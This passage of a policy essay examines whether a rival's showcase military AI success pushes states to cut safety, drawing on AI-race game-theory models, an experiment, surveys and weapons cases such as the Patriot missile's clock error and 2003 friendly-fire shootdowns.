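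In the model, the leader causes the disaster, because it cuts safety to avoid being overtaken. The claim about showcase victories, however, concerns the state that is behind. In the two-team public case, that state cuts safety even further, to zero when enmity is 1, but it never wins and so never uses its technology. A gap of 1 is "safe" only for this reason, which doesn't apply to militaries, since they still field their weapons after losing a technology race.

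### When luck can decide the race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the team with the highest score always wins, but in real research a team that is slightly behind may make the discovery first. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds this uncertainty to a race between two states.

Each state again has a performance score, *k*, equal to its capability minus its safety. State 1's chance of winning is

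e^(*m* × *k*₁) / (e^(*m* × *k*₁) + e^(*m* × *k*₂)),

where e is the mathematical constant 2.718, not enmity. The number *m* is the *decisiveness* of the race, or how reliably a better score leads to victory. If *m* is 0, the race is a coin toss. For a state that is 0.2 ahead, the chance of winning is 55 percent when *m* is 1, 77 percent when *m* is 6 and 98 percent when *m* is 20.

How tempting it is to cut safety depends on the race's decisiveness, meaning how much a lead determines who wins. When luck dominates, both states stay careful because giving up precautions gains them very little, but when a tiny lead settles the race, any precaution that slows a state down could make it lose. Emery-Xu and his coauthors find that risk rises with decisiveness under most conditions.

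They also find that decisiveness, *m*, determines whether public information is safer than private information. In their main example, with a capability range of 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public information is safer when *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is above. Public information can lead states to relax if it shows that they are far apart in capability, or to cut safety drastically if it shows that they are close. When decisiveness is low, states that are close gain little by cutting safety, so the first effect is stronger.

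The crossover at 6 is specific to this example, and the difference beyond it can be small. As *m* grows without limit, the model becomes the one in *Racing to the Precipice*, and with these values the formulas give a risk of about 49 percent whether information is private or public. The jump from 8 to 23 percent requires a wider capability range.

Decisiveness is hard to measure in a real race. Emery-Xu and his coauthors suggest that it is low in new fields and high when a technology improves on an existing one or when research is nearly finished. Their best example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments could forecast the remaining work with some confidence, and secrecy, spending and urgency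 all increased. In 1945 the United States went ahead with the first nuclear test, although some of its physicists still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Earlier calculations had shown that this was very unlikely, so the United States was accepting a small remaining risk more than skipping a check.

A showcase victory could raise decisiveness as well as reveal capability. A rival that doubted AI targeting support works at all may, after seeing it work, think money and effort are more likely to produce a usable system. If so, a victory would push a race toward the conditions in which public information is dangerous. This is an inference from the model, and nobody has measured whether officials' beliefs change this way.

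### Sputnik, the missile race and two quieter cases

Emery-Xu and his coauthors use four historical cases to illustrate how much risk a lagging state takes:

| What states know about each other | Small gap with the leader | Large gap with the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | Low risk: South Africa's nuclear program | High risk: the intercontinental missile race |
| Public information | High risk: the space race | Low risk: the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |

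The space race is the closest of the four to a showcase success, although Sputnik was a satellite, not a victory in war. Before the Soviet Union launched it in October 1957, the United States knew a Soviet program existed but underestimated its progress. President Eisenhower had not made speed a priority, but after the launch he gave new urgency to Vanguard, the delayed American satellite project. An American launch attempt failed that December, and the United States put its first satellite into orbit in January 1958, less than four months after Sputnik.

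This is good evidence that a visible success can speed up a rival that is close behind, but weaker evidence that it leads the rival to cut safety. The successful launch used an Army rocket instead of Vanguard, so the United States gained time partly by using hardware it already had. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* does not identify a test that anyone dropped to hurry the December launch.

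In the missile race, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". He hoped the United States would accept that it was far behind and give way. Instead, the U.S. Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of missiles by 1959, and the United States built its own as fast as it could. By 1961 it had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000.

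Emery-Xu and his coauthors attribute the American reaction to a lack of reliable information. They argue that the United States might not have pursued such a risky strategy if the Soviet Union had backed its claims with proof. But American planners believed the gap was large and raced anyway, so the case could count against the prediction that a state gives up when it believes it is far behind. The United States built many missiles, which is evidence about adoption but does not show that it tested each one less.

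The two low-risk cases have other explanations too. South Africa hid its nuclear program and assembled its first weapon in 1979 without setting off a race, but it also had few rivals able to join one. Most states that signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty know they could not catch up with the nuclear powers, but they also receive civilian nuclear technology under the treaty and would face punishment for breaking it. Researchers chose these four cases to illustrate a theory, so the cases cannot test it, especially since they differ in many ways besides information and the size of the gap.

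### When a laggard gambles

In both models, states choose their level of safety once. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), instead models two states that repeatedly decide whether to use a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. A state that waits may learn to use the technology safely, but its opponent may win in the meantime.

They compare the situation to runners near the end of a race. Runners who are level can win fairly and have something to lose by cheating. A runner who is hopelessly behind gives up. The runner most tempted to cheat is behind but still close enough to win by cheating.

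A simplified example with invented probabilities shows why a lagging state might cut safety. As in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state's payoff is 0 if it wins, −1 if there is a disaster, and minus the level of enmity between the states if it loses. A laggard that waits is certain to lose. If it cuts safety to try to win, it faces a 20 percent risk of causing a disaster.

- With an enmity of 0.6 and a 30 percent chance that the gamble wins, the expected cost of gambling is 0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.50. Waiting costs 0.60, so the laggard gambles.
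- With an enmity of only 0.3, gambling costs 0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.35. Waiting costs 0.30, so the laggard waits.
- With an enmity of 0.6 but only a 5 percent chance of winning, gambling costs 0.2 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.65. Waiting costs 0.60, so the laggard waits.

This conflicts with *Racing to the Precipice*, in which the closest races are always the most dangerous. If states can wait and learn, two bitter rivals can be safer when they are level than when one is moderately behind. A showcase would then be most worrying if it revealed a moderate gap. Because the models differ on which gaps are dangerous, an analyst who knew exactly how far China was behind the United States still could not predict the effect on caution.

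Stafford and his coauthors also describe *risk compensation*, in which people take more risks because something has become safer. In one example, with an enmity of 0.3, each use of the most powerful version of the technology carries a fixed chance of disaster. If that chance is above about 20 percent, both states can settle on holding back. If research lowers it below 17 percent, both use that version at every stage, and the total risk over the race can rise.

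A showcase could have a similar effect without making the technology any safer. A rival that sees a campaign with few visible errors may conclude that the technology is less dangerous than it had thought, and use it sooner. The states in *Safety Not Guaranteed* know the true risk, but a government that judges it from the winner's publicity could take on more risk because the technology looks safer than it is.

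### How visibility can support restraint

Competitors who can watch each other may also find it easier to hold back. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two AI companies that can change speed at any time, while safety research advances at its own steady pace. Whenever the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

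Suppose racing raises both companies' profits by 4 percent a year, and safety research moves at half the companies' top speed. If both slow down to match it, their profits grow by 2 percent a year with no risk of disaster. Racing forever is better for them only if the risk of disaster it creates is below about 2 percent a year. Above that level, both would prefer to slow down, though each must also trust the other not to speed up.

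Fudenberg and Koh find that racing is the only stable outcome when the risk is low, that racing and pacing, or restraint, can both be stable when it is moderate, and that only pacing is stable when it is high. Pacing works because each company knows that if it speeds up, its competitor will see this and respond. If companies can hide new capabilities for a while, one that speeds up can build a larger lead before anyone reacts, which makes pacing harder to sustain.

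A battlefield success gives much less visibility than this. It reveals what one state had already built, at a moment that state partly chose, but it doesn't let either side monitor the other's later progress. It might still help if it convinced both governments that the technology was dangerous, but a quick, easy victory is likely to leave the opposite impression.

Another recent model, from *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), treats speed and safety as separate outcomes. In the model, giving each company more resources always makes advanced AI arrive sooner, but whether it also makes the AI more dangerous depends on how many companies are competing. If the same holds for states, a larger AI budget after a rival's victory would be evidence of faster adoption but would not show whether caution had fallen.

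### How well a race describes military adoption

The models fit a race to invent a decisive weapon better than the spread of a useful one. In all of them except Fudenberg and Koh's, the contest ends when someone wins. Adopting AI targeting support has no such end, because a state that fields it two years after its rival can still use it for decades, and both states will replace the software many times.

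Emery-Xu and his coauthors accept this limit. They expect little corner-cutting on a new fighter or tank, even between bitter rivals, because a state that comes second is only slightly worse off than one that comes first. In the models, enmity is low whenever the prize is small. With two teams, a capability range of 4 and an enmity of 0.1, the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give a risk of about 2.5 percent under both private and public information, so revealing a lead has almost no effect. How far the theory applies to AI targeting support therefore depends on whether governments regard such support as a better tool or as something that could decide a war on its own.

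The models also assume a disaster hurts all sides equally. Many military failures mainly harm the user's own forces, like the Osprey crash that killed American servicemembers, or civilians, like the missile strike on the school in Minab. Suppose skipping a test saves a government time worth 2 but adds a 10 percent chance of an accident that does 30 worth of harm. If the government's own forces would suffer all of it, the expected harm is 3 and the government should run the test. If foreign civilians would suffer most of it and the government counts only 5 of the 30, the expected harm it counts is 0.5, so it skips the test even without a rival. A race model with shared disasters can therefore overstate the danger to a state's own crews while leaving out much of the danger to civilians.

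Some military uses of AI carry shared risks. Stafford and his coauthors give the example of a system that analyzes intelligence, wrongly concludes that an attack is imminent and recommends striking first. The resulting war could devastate both countries. Emery-Xu and his coauthors also study races in which the loser's safety matters as well as the winner's, which is closer to a world where several militaries field their own systems. If the winner's safety is 0.9, the loser's is 0.5 and both count equally, the combined safety is only 0.7. They find that the risk rises in these races because each state bears the burden of its own precautions but shares the benefit with the others.

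Another problem with subtracting safety from capability is that testing improves a targeting system, even though precautions such as human approval can slow it down. A program that mistakes trucks for missile launchers wastes missiles, so a military that skips trials to save a year may end up with a less effective weapon. The trade-off in military adoption is mainly between getting a weapon soon and getting a good one. A government has much more reason to choose speed if it expects a war next year than if it expects a long competition.

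Finally, a showcase reveals only one side's capability. In the public-information models, both states know both capabilities, and the leader cuts safety because it can see how close the laggard is. After the Gulf War, China knew more about American weapons, but the United States had learned nothing new about China's. The models also leave out the possibility that a state counters its rival's weapons, for example by digging in or buying decoys, instead of racing.

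### An experiment with paired players

One way to test whether people cut safety under competitive pressure is to have them play a game. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited participants online and paired them. Each played a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half.

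Unsafe also paid more in each round:

| Player's choice | Opponent chose Safe | Opponent chose Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2.0 |

A race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and the players did not know when it would end. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, or 50 if they tied. A winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything. The risk grew with the share of Unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the version of the game.

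Always choosing Safe was a good strategy only if the other player did the same. Over nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would tie and finish with 59 points each at no risk. Against an opponent who always chose Unsafe, a player who stuck to Safe would lose the prize and finish with 5.4 points.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected players to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and they expected players who liked risk, as measured by a separate test, to choose it more often. Neither prediction held. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, so the findings below are exploratory and more likely to be due to chance than confirmed predictions would be.

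The clearest pattern was that players imitated their opponents. When the race was level and a player had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. This result was statistically strong in every version of the analysis that included it.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter in one version of the analysis, so players who were behind tended to take more risk. But the p-value was 0.048, just under the usual 0.05 threshold, and in another version the effect was slightly smaller and not statistically significant. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimated effect was reversed, with those who were ahead slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

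The game is only indirect evidence about showcases. Players always saw their opponent's progress, so the experiment did not compare private with public information, and nobody watched a rival suddenly win. Players also responded to an opponent's risky choices, whereas a battlefield success shows rivals the result and usually hides any risks the winner took to get it. If imitation drives unsafe behavior, news that the winner had waived its own tests might weaken rivals' caution more than news of its victory. In the game, only the player who took a risk was exposed to the danger, whereas most race models assume a shared disaster. Participants, 44 percent of whom were from South Africa, played for small sums with no institution, law or chain of command to restrain them.

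### What the public supports when rivals move first

Surveys have much larger samples, but they measure opinion, not behavior. Americans are more willing to build AI weapons if other countries build them first. In a Gallup survey reported by Vigers and Lall in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, 39 percent supported developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 48 percent opposed it. When respondents were asked to suppose that other countries had developed them first, 53 percent were in favor and 32 percent opposed. According to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025), Gallup surveyed 3,128 adults in April and May 2025, and strong support doubled from 12 to 25 percent under that scenario.

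The same pattern appeared in an earlier Brookings survey, where support for developing AI for warfare rose from 30 to 45 percent if adversaries were already doing so. In the 2016 Duck of Minerva post *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons*, Michael Horowitz also reported that support for autonomous weapons increased when he presented them as more necessary.

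*AI on the Battlefield?* tests the effect experimentally in a survey of 2,500 Americans. Telling respondents that rivals were already developing lethal autonomous weapons increased support for developing them. Telling them that allies were doing so also increased support, which suggests that fear of an enemy is not the whole explanation. People may also think a weapon is more acceptable, or more likely to work, if friendly countries want it.

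In these data, competition from other countries affected whether respondents wanted a weapon, but not whether they supported international cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield. Respondents could want their own country to keep up and still want limits for everyone. This is some of the most useful evidence available on the claim about showcases, because it separates wanting a weapon from wanting fewer restrictions.

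Other American surveys fit this result. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, found that 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. Only 9 percent preferred speed, although 85 percent thought countries were already competing for the most advanced AI. The question was about AI in general and named no particular rule, so we may learn little from it about views on weapons trials. In a survey by CISSM, a research center at the University of Maryland, 74 percent favored working toward a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons. Respondents had first read arguments on both sides, and a majority had found the argument that restraint could give enemies an advantage convincing.

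Opinion outside the United States is harder to connect to rivalry. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 9,000 people in China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries. They asked how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from finding supply routes in satellite images to a defense system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. People in every country were least supportive of that defense system, but its average rating fell below the middle of the seven-point scale only in Britain.

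Some of the results fit the idea that fear increases support. People who saw more risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. The researchers suggest that people who find AI powerful and dangerous may think their country can't do without it, though these people may simply consider AI important. In Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland, people who distrusted Russia also tended to be more supportive of military AI.

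Other results fit this explanation poorly. Trust or distrust of China made no clear difference to support for military AI anywhere, not even in Taiwan. People with more confidence in international rules were more supportive, although the researchers had expected the most support from those who saw the world as lawless. The best predictor of support by far was whether people thought AI was good for society in general. The survey took place in January 2026, the month before the Iran campaign, so it could serve as a baseline for measuring whether the campaign changed opinion.

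Public support for autonomous weapons may depend more on what people know about the weapons' failures than on who the enemy is. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* summarizes an experiment that Ondřej Rosendorf and three colleagues ran in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Telling people about the risk of hitting the wrong target affected their support similarly in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Publicizing a weapon's success while hiding its errors could therefore raise support by withholding information that would lower it.

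Two American polls fall on either side of the start of the Iran campaign. On February 25, three days before the bombing began, ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) found that 21 percent wanted to develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons, while 49 percent wanted to research them without deploying them. *Three Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, surveyed 2,200 adults from March 6 to 8. In its detailed results, 66 percent said the military should definitely or probably have safeguards against using AI for domestic mass surveillance and for fully autonomous weapons without human oversight. The questions differed too much to show whether opinion changed. At most, the March poll indicates that demand for safeguards was still high a week into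 the campaign.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies observed officials deciding whether to waive a test. The players in the race experiment had no weapon to test, and the survey respondents have no say over test schedules. Officials might react more strongly to a rival's victory than these participants did, because they would be responsible for falling behind, or less strongly, because they know the technology's faults and would have to answer for an accident.

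*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) has the sample closest to such officials. Its survey experiment measured what affects trust in AI for strategic decisions among officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. Officers who trust a system more may ask for fewer trials, but they could trust it and still not sign a waiver.

In a fairly simple direct test, researchers could give program managers and testing officials the same file on an AI targeting program that is behind schedule, and ask which of its remaining trials they would postpone. Some participants would read that a rival had just won a war with similar software, some that it had won through better training, and some would read nothing about a war. If the first group postponed more trials than either of the others, this would be good evidence that credit for a technology can weaken caution. The choices would still be hypothetical,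 and officials who know that researchers are watching might be more careful than usual.

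## What militaries skip when they field weapons in a hurry

Weapons programs show what militaries skip under pressure and what happens afterward. Most of the detailed evidence is American, because the United States publishes the kinds of audits and accident investigations that China and Russia keep secret. This evidence is therefore better for judging whether shortcuts cause failures than whether a rival's victory leads militaries to take them.

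### Six kinds of shortcut

| Shortcut | What the military gives up | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fielding a prototype | Trials of the finished version, plus spare parts, manuals and trained mechanics | Joint STARS radar aircraft, 1991 |
| Overlapping development with production | The chance to fix a design before building it in quantity | F-35 fighter |
| Urgent-need purchasing | Most of the usual review of what the weapon must do and how reliably | GBU-28 bomb, 1991 |
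| Waiving a test | Knowledge of how the weapon behaves in one particular condition | Osprey in vortex ring state |
| Thin operator training | The crew's ability to notice and correct a fault | Patriot crews before 2003 |
| Reuse outside tested conditions | The relevance of earlier test results | Patriot against Iraqi Scuds, 1991 |

Using a weapon outside the conditions it was tested in is the easiest shortcut to overlook, because nobody has to approve it. A weapon can pass every planned test and then be used in a war its planners did not anticipate.

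Two weapons rushed into the 1991 Gulf War made haste look wise. Joint STARS was a converted airliner whose radar could track vehicles over a wide area. The Air Force sent its two prototypes to Saudi Arabia that January, years before the aircraft was due to enter service, and they flew 49 missions and found Iraqi columns moving at night. The GBU-28 was a laser-guided bomb for destroying deep bunkers. Engineers made the first ones in a few weeks from old howitzer barrels and tested them by dropping one from an aircraft and driving another into concrete on a rocket sled. On the last night of the war, American crews dropped two on a command bunker near Baghdad, and one missed while the other broke through.

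Neither success is strong evidence that rushing is safe. The radar aircraft flew with some of their developers on board, which an ordinary squadron could not count on. Two bombs are far too few to estimate a failure rate. Few people would have died if either weapon had failed. Joint STARS later had disappointing results in operational testing, and Congress's auditors called the Pentagon's 1996 decision to start full production premature.

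### How the Patriot became famous

The Patriot air-defense missile is the best-documented case of a weapon whose fame may have made its owners careless. The US Army designed it to shoot down aircraft over Europe. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the Patriot could not engage Iraq's Al-Hussein, a modified Scud ballistic missile that flew faster than the Soviet missiles the Patriot was meant to face. The Army had only three of the newer PAC-2 interceptors, whose fuse and warhead could destroy an incoming warhead. GAO testified to Congress that the Army and its main contractor, Raytheon, changed the software in less than a week. By the end of January 1991, about 600 PAC-2s were in the Gulf region.

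During the Gulf War, officials said the Patriot was destroying every Scud it engaged. The House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile in the Gulf War* (1992) reported that the claim fell to 96 percent in testimony after the war, then to 80, 70 and 52 percent. By then the Army had high confidence of a kill for only 25 percent of the warheads it targeted. GAO found strong evidence, such as Patriot fragments in a recovered Scud, for about 9 percent of engagements and weaker evidence for another 16 percent.

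The 9 percent counts only the successes that the evidence firmly supports. The true rate could be higher, but the Army collected too little data for anyone to calculate it. Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, studied television footage of roughly 25 attempted intercepts and concluded that all but two to four had missed by hundreds of meters or more. The Patriot's defenders answered that a Scud moves so far between video frames that even a hit would look like a miss, and experts told GAO (1992) that the footage was unreliable. The defenders also pointed out that the Scuds had done surprisingly little damage. But the House committee found that some Scuds that no Patriot had engaged also broke up or failed to explode properly.

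Honest mistakes explain much of the exaggeration. A Patriot explodes near the point where its computer expects the target to be, so viewers saw a flash whether or not it destroyed anything. The computer recorded a "probable kill" even when the Patriot exploded up to six times too far away to be effective. The poorly built Scuds also broke apart in flight, and crews fired at least 45 percent of their 158 Patriots at debris or false targets. In several cases, operators reported destroying more warheads than Iraq had launched missiles.

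### The clock error at Dhahran

On February 25, 1991, a Scud hit an American barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot battery protecting the nearby air base did not fire at it. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to a tiny error in how the battery's computer calculated time.

The computer counted time in tenths of a second and converted the count into seconds to predict where a Scud would appear next. In binary, one tenth is an endless string of digits, as one third is in decimals. The computer could store only 24 bits, so it cut the string short and lost about 0.000000095 seconds with every tenth of a second it counted. The error then grew with running time:

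- After one hour, or 36,000 tenths of a second, it was 36,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.0034 seconds.
- After 100 hours, it was about 0.34 seconds.
- At roughly 2,000 meters per second, a Scud travels about 687 meters in that time.

The radar confirmed a target by looking for it inside a small calculated area called the range gate. If the gate shifted by half or more, the system could no longer track the Scud. The shift reached that point, 137 meters, after the system had run for about 20 hours. The battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours.

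The Army had known about the problem for two weeks. On February 11, Israeli data showed that the gate shifted by 20 percent after eight hours. The Army released corrected software on February 16 but had to deliver it to every battery during the war. On February 21, the Patriot office warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was, because officials assumed that nobody would run a battery long enough for it to fail. The corrected software reached Dhahran on February 26, the day after the attack.

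This case strongly supports the claim's fourth step, that shortcuts cause failures that testing would have caught. Running a Patriot battery for a day and measuring the range gate would have exposed the fault, and the Army ran an endurance test after the war. But no official had waived that test to save time. The Army had designed the Patriot to move often and operate for only a few hours in one place, and no rival's victory prompted its decision to use the system to guard fixed sites around the clock.

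### Fame abroad and trust at home

The corrections of 1992 did little to hurt sales. Saudi Arabia had ordered Patriots in 1990, before the system had been fired at a Scud, and it ordered more after the war. Kuwait and Taiwan also bought the system within a few years. Two former Pentagon officials writing for CNAS (2019) still said that the Patriot "earned fame during the Gulf War". As with Turkish drones after 2020, the buyers were friendly with the country that had demonstrated the weapon, so their orders do not show that a rival adopted anything sooner or skipped a test.

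The effect on the US Army was probably larger. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) is an account by an Army psychologist who had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s. The system has a semi-automatic mode, in which a person must authorize each shot, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless a person stops it. The Army took the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where it was unlikely to hit a friendly aircraft by mistake. The Patriot worked in much more crowded skies, and early studies found that its software handled ambiguous cases poorly. The Army therefore initially instructed crews not to use the automatic mode.

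Ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to control each step, so crews switched to automatic mode in 1991. Hawley writes that the Army came home "very full of itself" and began to trust that mode too much. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning about this, but he could not persuade the officials responsible for the system or its training. The Army later shortened training and staffed its crews with less experienced people.

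### The shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot's next war was the invasion of Iraq. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas and almost certainly stopped at least eight. But Patriots also shot down two friendly aircraft, and a third friendly aircraft attacked a Patriot.

On March 23, 2003, a Patriot system's software classified a British Tornado bomber as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew fired in self-defense and killed both airmen. Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot took the radar for an enemy system and destroyed it with a missile, but nobody was hurt.

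By early April, commanders were keeping launchers on standby so that someone would check again before firing. Radar interference then created a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired immediately. With no missile there, the interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18 instead, killing the pilot.

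The general in charge of Army air defense complained afterward of his crews' "absolute trust in automation". Psychologists call this *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on a machine more than its record justifies. People with this bias stop checking for errors and accept the machine's recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it. The bias gets worse when the machine performs well, because each correct answer makes checking seem less necessary. Operators also get less practice at taking over, so they need longer to understand the situation when something goes wrong.

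Crews can trust even a very accurate system too much. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the campaign. Suppose the software mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile. It would have produced about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so almost a third of its alarms would have been wrong. A crew told only that the system was almost never wrong would not expect so many false alarms.

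Two aircraft lost in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000. By the rule of three, ruling out that error rate would take about 60,000 sorties without an error, far more than any trial could include. Yet much smaller tests had already exposed the weakness. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reports that a series of operational tests had shown the software misclassifying targets. The Army did not fully fix the problem or teach crews about it. The Defense Science Board similarly found that the electronic system for telling friend from foe had performed poorly in many exercises, and was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it.

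In this case, the Army ran the tests but did not act on the results. An auditor who counted only canceled trials would have missed this shortcut.

### How much of 2003 goes back to 1991

Hawley had a close view of the Patriot's history, and the Army's findings support parts of his account. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing that said crews had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, since 1991, and had lost some of the skills needed to track aircraft. An Army board of inquiry also criticized training for drilling routines instead of judgment.

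But Hawley had also written the warning that the Army ignored, which may have led him to overstate the role of complacency. The whole Army shrank by about a third after the Cold War, which could also explain the training cuts. Crews would have needed the automatic mode against ballistic missiles even if the Patriot had never become famous.

In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Ding (2024) traces the origins of the shootdowns to before the Gulf War, pointing to a 1985 software contract under which soldiers could not properly try the system until its design was nearly finished. In 1983, congressional auditors had reported that the Army was going ahead with Patriot production although tests had revealed major problems.

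Ding also describes a similar accident involving a system that was not known for a famous victory. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Its Aegis combat system correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending. In the 1970s an engineer at the company that built Aegis had argued for a display showing whether an aircraft was gaining or losing altitude. The company left it out, so sailors had to work this out during combat by comparing readings.

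The three incidents of 2003 also had different causes. The F-16 pilot's attack had little to do with trust in the Patriot. Misclassification and a faulty identification system explain much of the Tornado's loss, and the Patriot crew had very little time to correct the errors. Overconfidence played a larger part in the F/A-18's loss, since more skeptical crews might have questioned the false track or kept the system out of automatic mode.

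The Patriot's reputation from 1991 therefore probably made the accidents more likely by weakening the last safeguard, a crew prepared to doubt the machine, though it did not create the faults the crew needed to catch. The House committee and GAO had corrected the record 11 years before the shootdowns, but better numbers were not enough to undo the damage. The committee had also warned that exaggerated claims could endanger American soldiers. However, it was worried that the Patriot would miss incoming missiles, and the deaths in 2003 came from Patriots that hit the wrong targets.

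All of this concerns the military that used the weapon successfully. A rival doesn't have its own record of success to make it complacent, although it might copy the winner's confidence along with the weapon.

### Missile defense in 2002

The United States relaxed testing for a much larger program, missile defense, without a battlefield success to encourage it. In January 2002, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld exempted the new Missile Defense Agency from much of the usual process for setting requirements and approving purchases. On December 11, an interceptor for long-range missiles failed a flight test because its kill vehicle, the part that hits the target, did not separate from its rocket. Six days later, President George W. Bush announced that the United States would field such interceptors in 2004.

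The military put the first interceptor in its silo in Alaska in July 2004. In the next two flight tests, in December 2004 and February 2005, the interceptor did not launch. An interceptor of the type in the silos first hit a target in September 2006, more than two years after fielding began.

The Bush administration argued that some defense was better than none and that the agency could improve the system while it was in service. North Korea had fired a long-range rocket over Japan in 1998, and Bush had promised missile defenses while campaigning. The Patriot's fame may have helped a little, since Congress had passed a law in 1991 calling for a limited national missile defense. But by 2002 the claims about the Patriot had long been discredited, and the new interceptors used a different technology.

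Domestic politics also affected testing of other weapons. A *Newsweek* investigation that Ding cites found that the Navy feared Congress would cut off the money if Aegis failed its trials. The Osprey program dropped tests under pressure from a funding deadline. Because programs often take shortcuts without a foreign victory, a shortcut taken after one is weak evidence that the victory caused it. An investigator would need evidence of the motive, such as a memo that cites the rival's success as the reason to cancel a trial.

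### Danzig's warning about superiority

Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, argues in CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018) that pursuing military superiority increases the risk of accidents even when it succeeds. He accepts that superior weapons can deter attacks, but deterrence doesn't prevent accidents because nobody decides to cause them. New technology, including American inventions, also spreads quickly, often to states that spend less on safety. An engineered pathogen or a faulty AI system that escapes their control could harm Americans too.

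Unlike the race models, this argument does not assume that anyone lowers their standards. As more militaries field more automated systems, those systems have more ways to interact. Two militaries with automated systems form one pair that could misread each other, while five form ten pairs. Failures of this kind occurred even within one coalition in the Iraq war, when the F-16 pilot mistook a Patriot for an enemy system and when radar interference created the false missile track.

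The weakest step in Danzig's argument is the claim that proliferation "almost invariably closely follows" innovation, because aircraft carriers and precision strike both spread slowly. AI software should spread more easily, so the argument fits it better than it fits most earlier weapons.

Danzig also doubts that keeping a person in charge of the final decision offers much protection. In Breaking Defense's *Why a Human in the Loop Can't Control AI* (2018), he calls for designers to build in safeguards from the start, as they did for nuclear weapons. Experience with the Patriot supports his doubt about human control, since Hawley concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is, in practice, fully automatic.

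### What the critics of testing get right

Militaries have their own reasons to want weapons that work, and they can correct mistakes quickly. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its permission, and the units did not fire again during the campaign, but three airmen had already died. Militaries that want reliable weapons can still miss faults. In 1991 American commanders refused to attach data recorders to their Patriots because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. Israeli commanders used the recorders, and their data revealed the clock error.

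People can also die because a weapon or vehicle arrives late. In February 2005, Marines in Iraq urgently requested more than 1,000 armored trucks with hulls shaped to deflect blasts from roadside bombs. The Pentagon did not make such vehicles a top priority until 2007. It then bought thousands while testing continued, and although some rolled over on bad roads, they protected their crews far better than the Humvees they replaced. Rushing to adapt the Patriot in 1990 was also reasonable, because waiting for a complete test program would have left Israel and Saudi Arabia without any missile defense.

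Speed and care can go together. Ding's example is Kessel Run, an Air Force unit that releases software in short cycles and revises it with the people who use it. Its planning software helped manage the evacuation of more than 120,000 people from Kabul in 2021. The operation grew beyond what the software could handle, and programmers fixed outages as they happened. The slower program that Kessel Run replaced had little contact with its users even after ten years.

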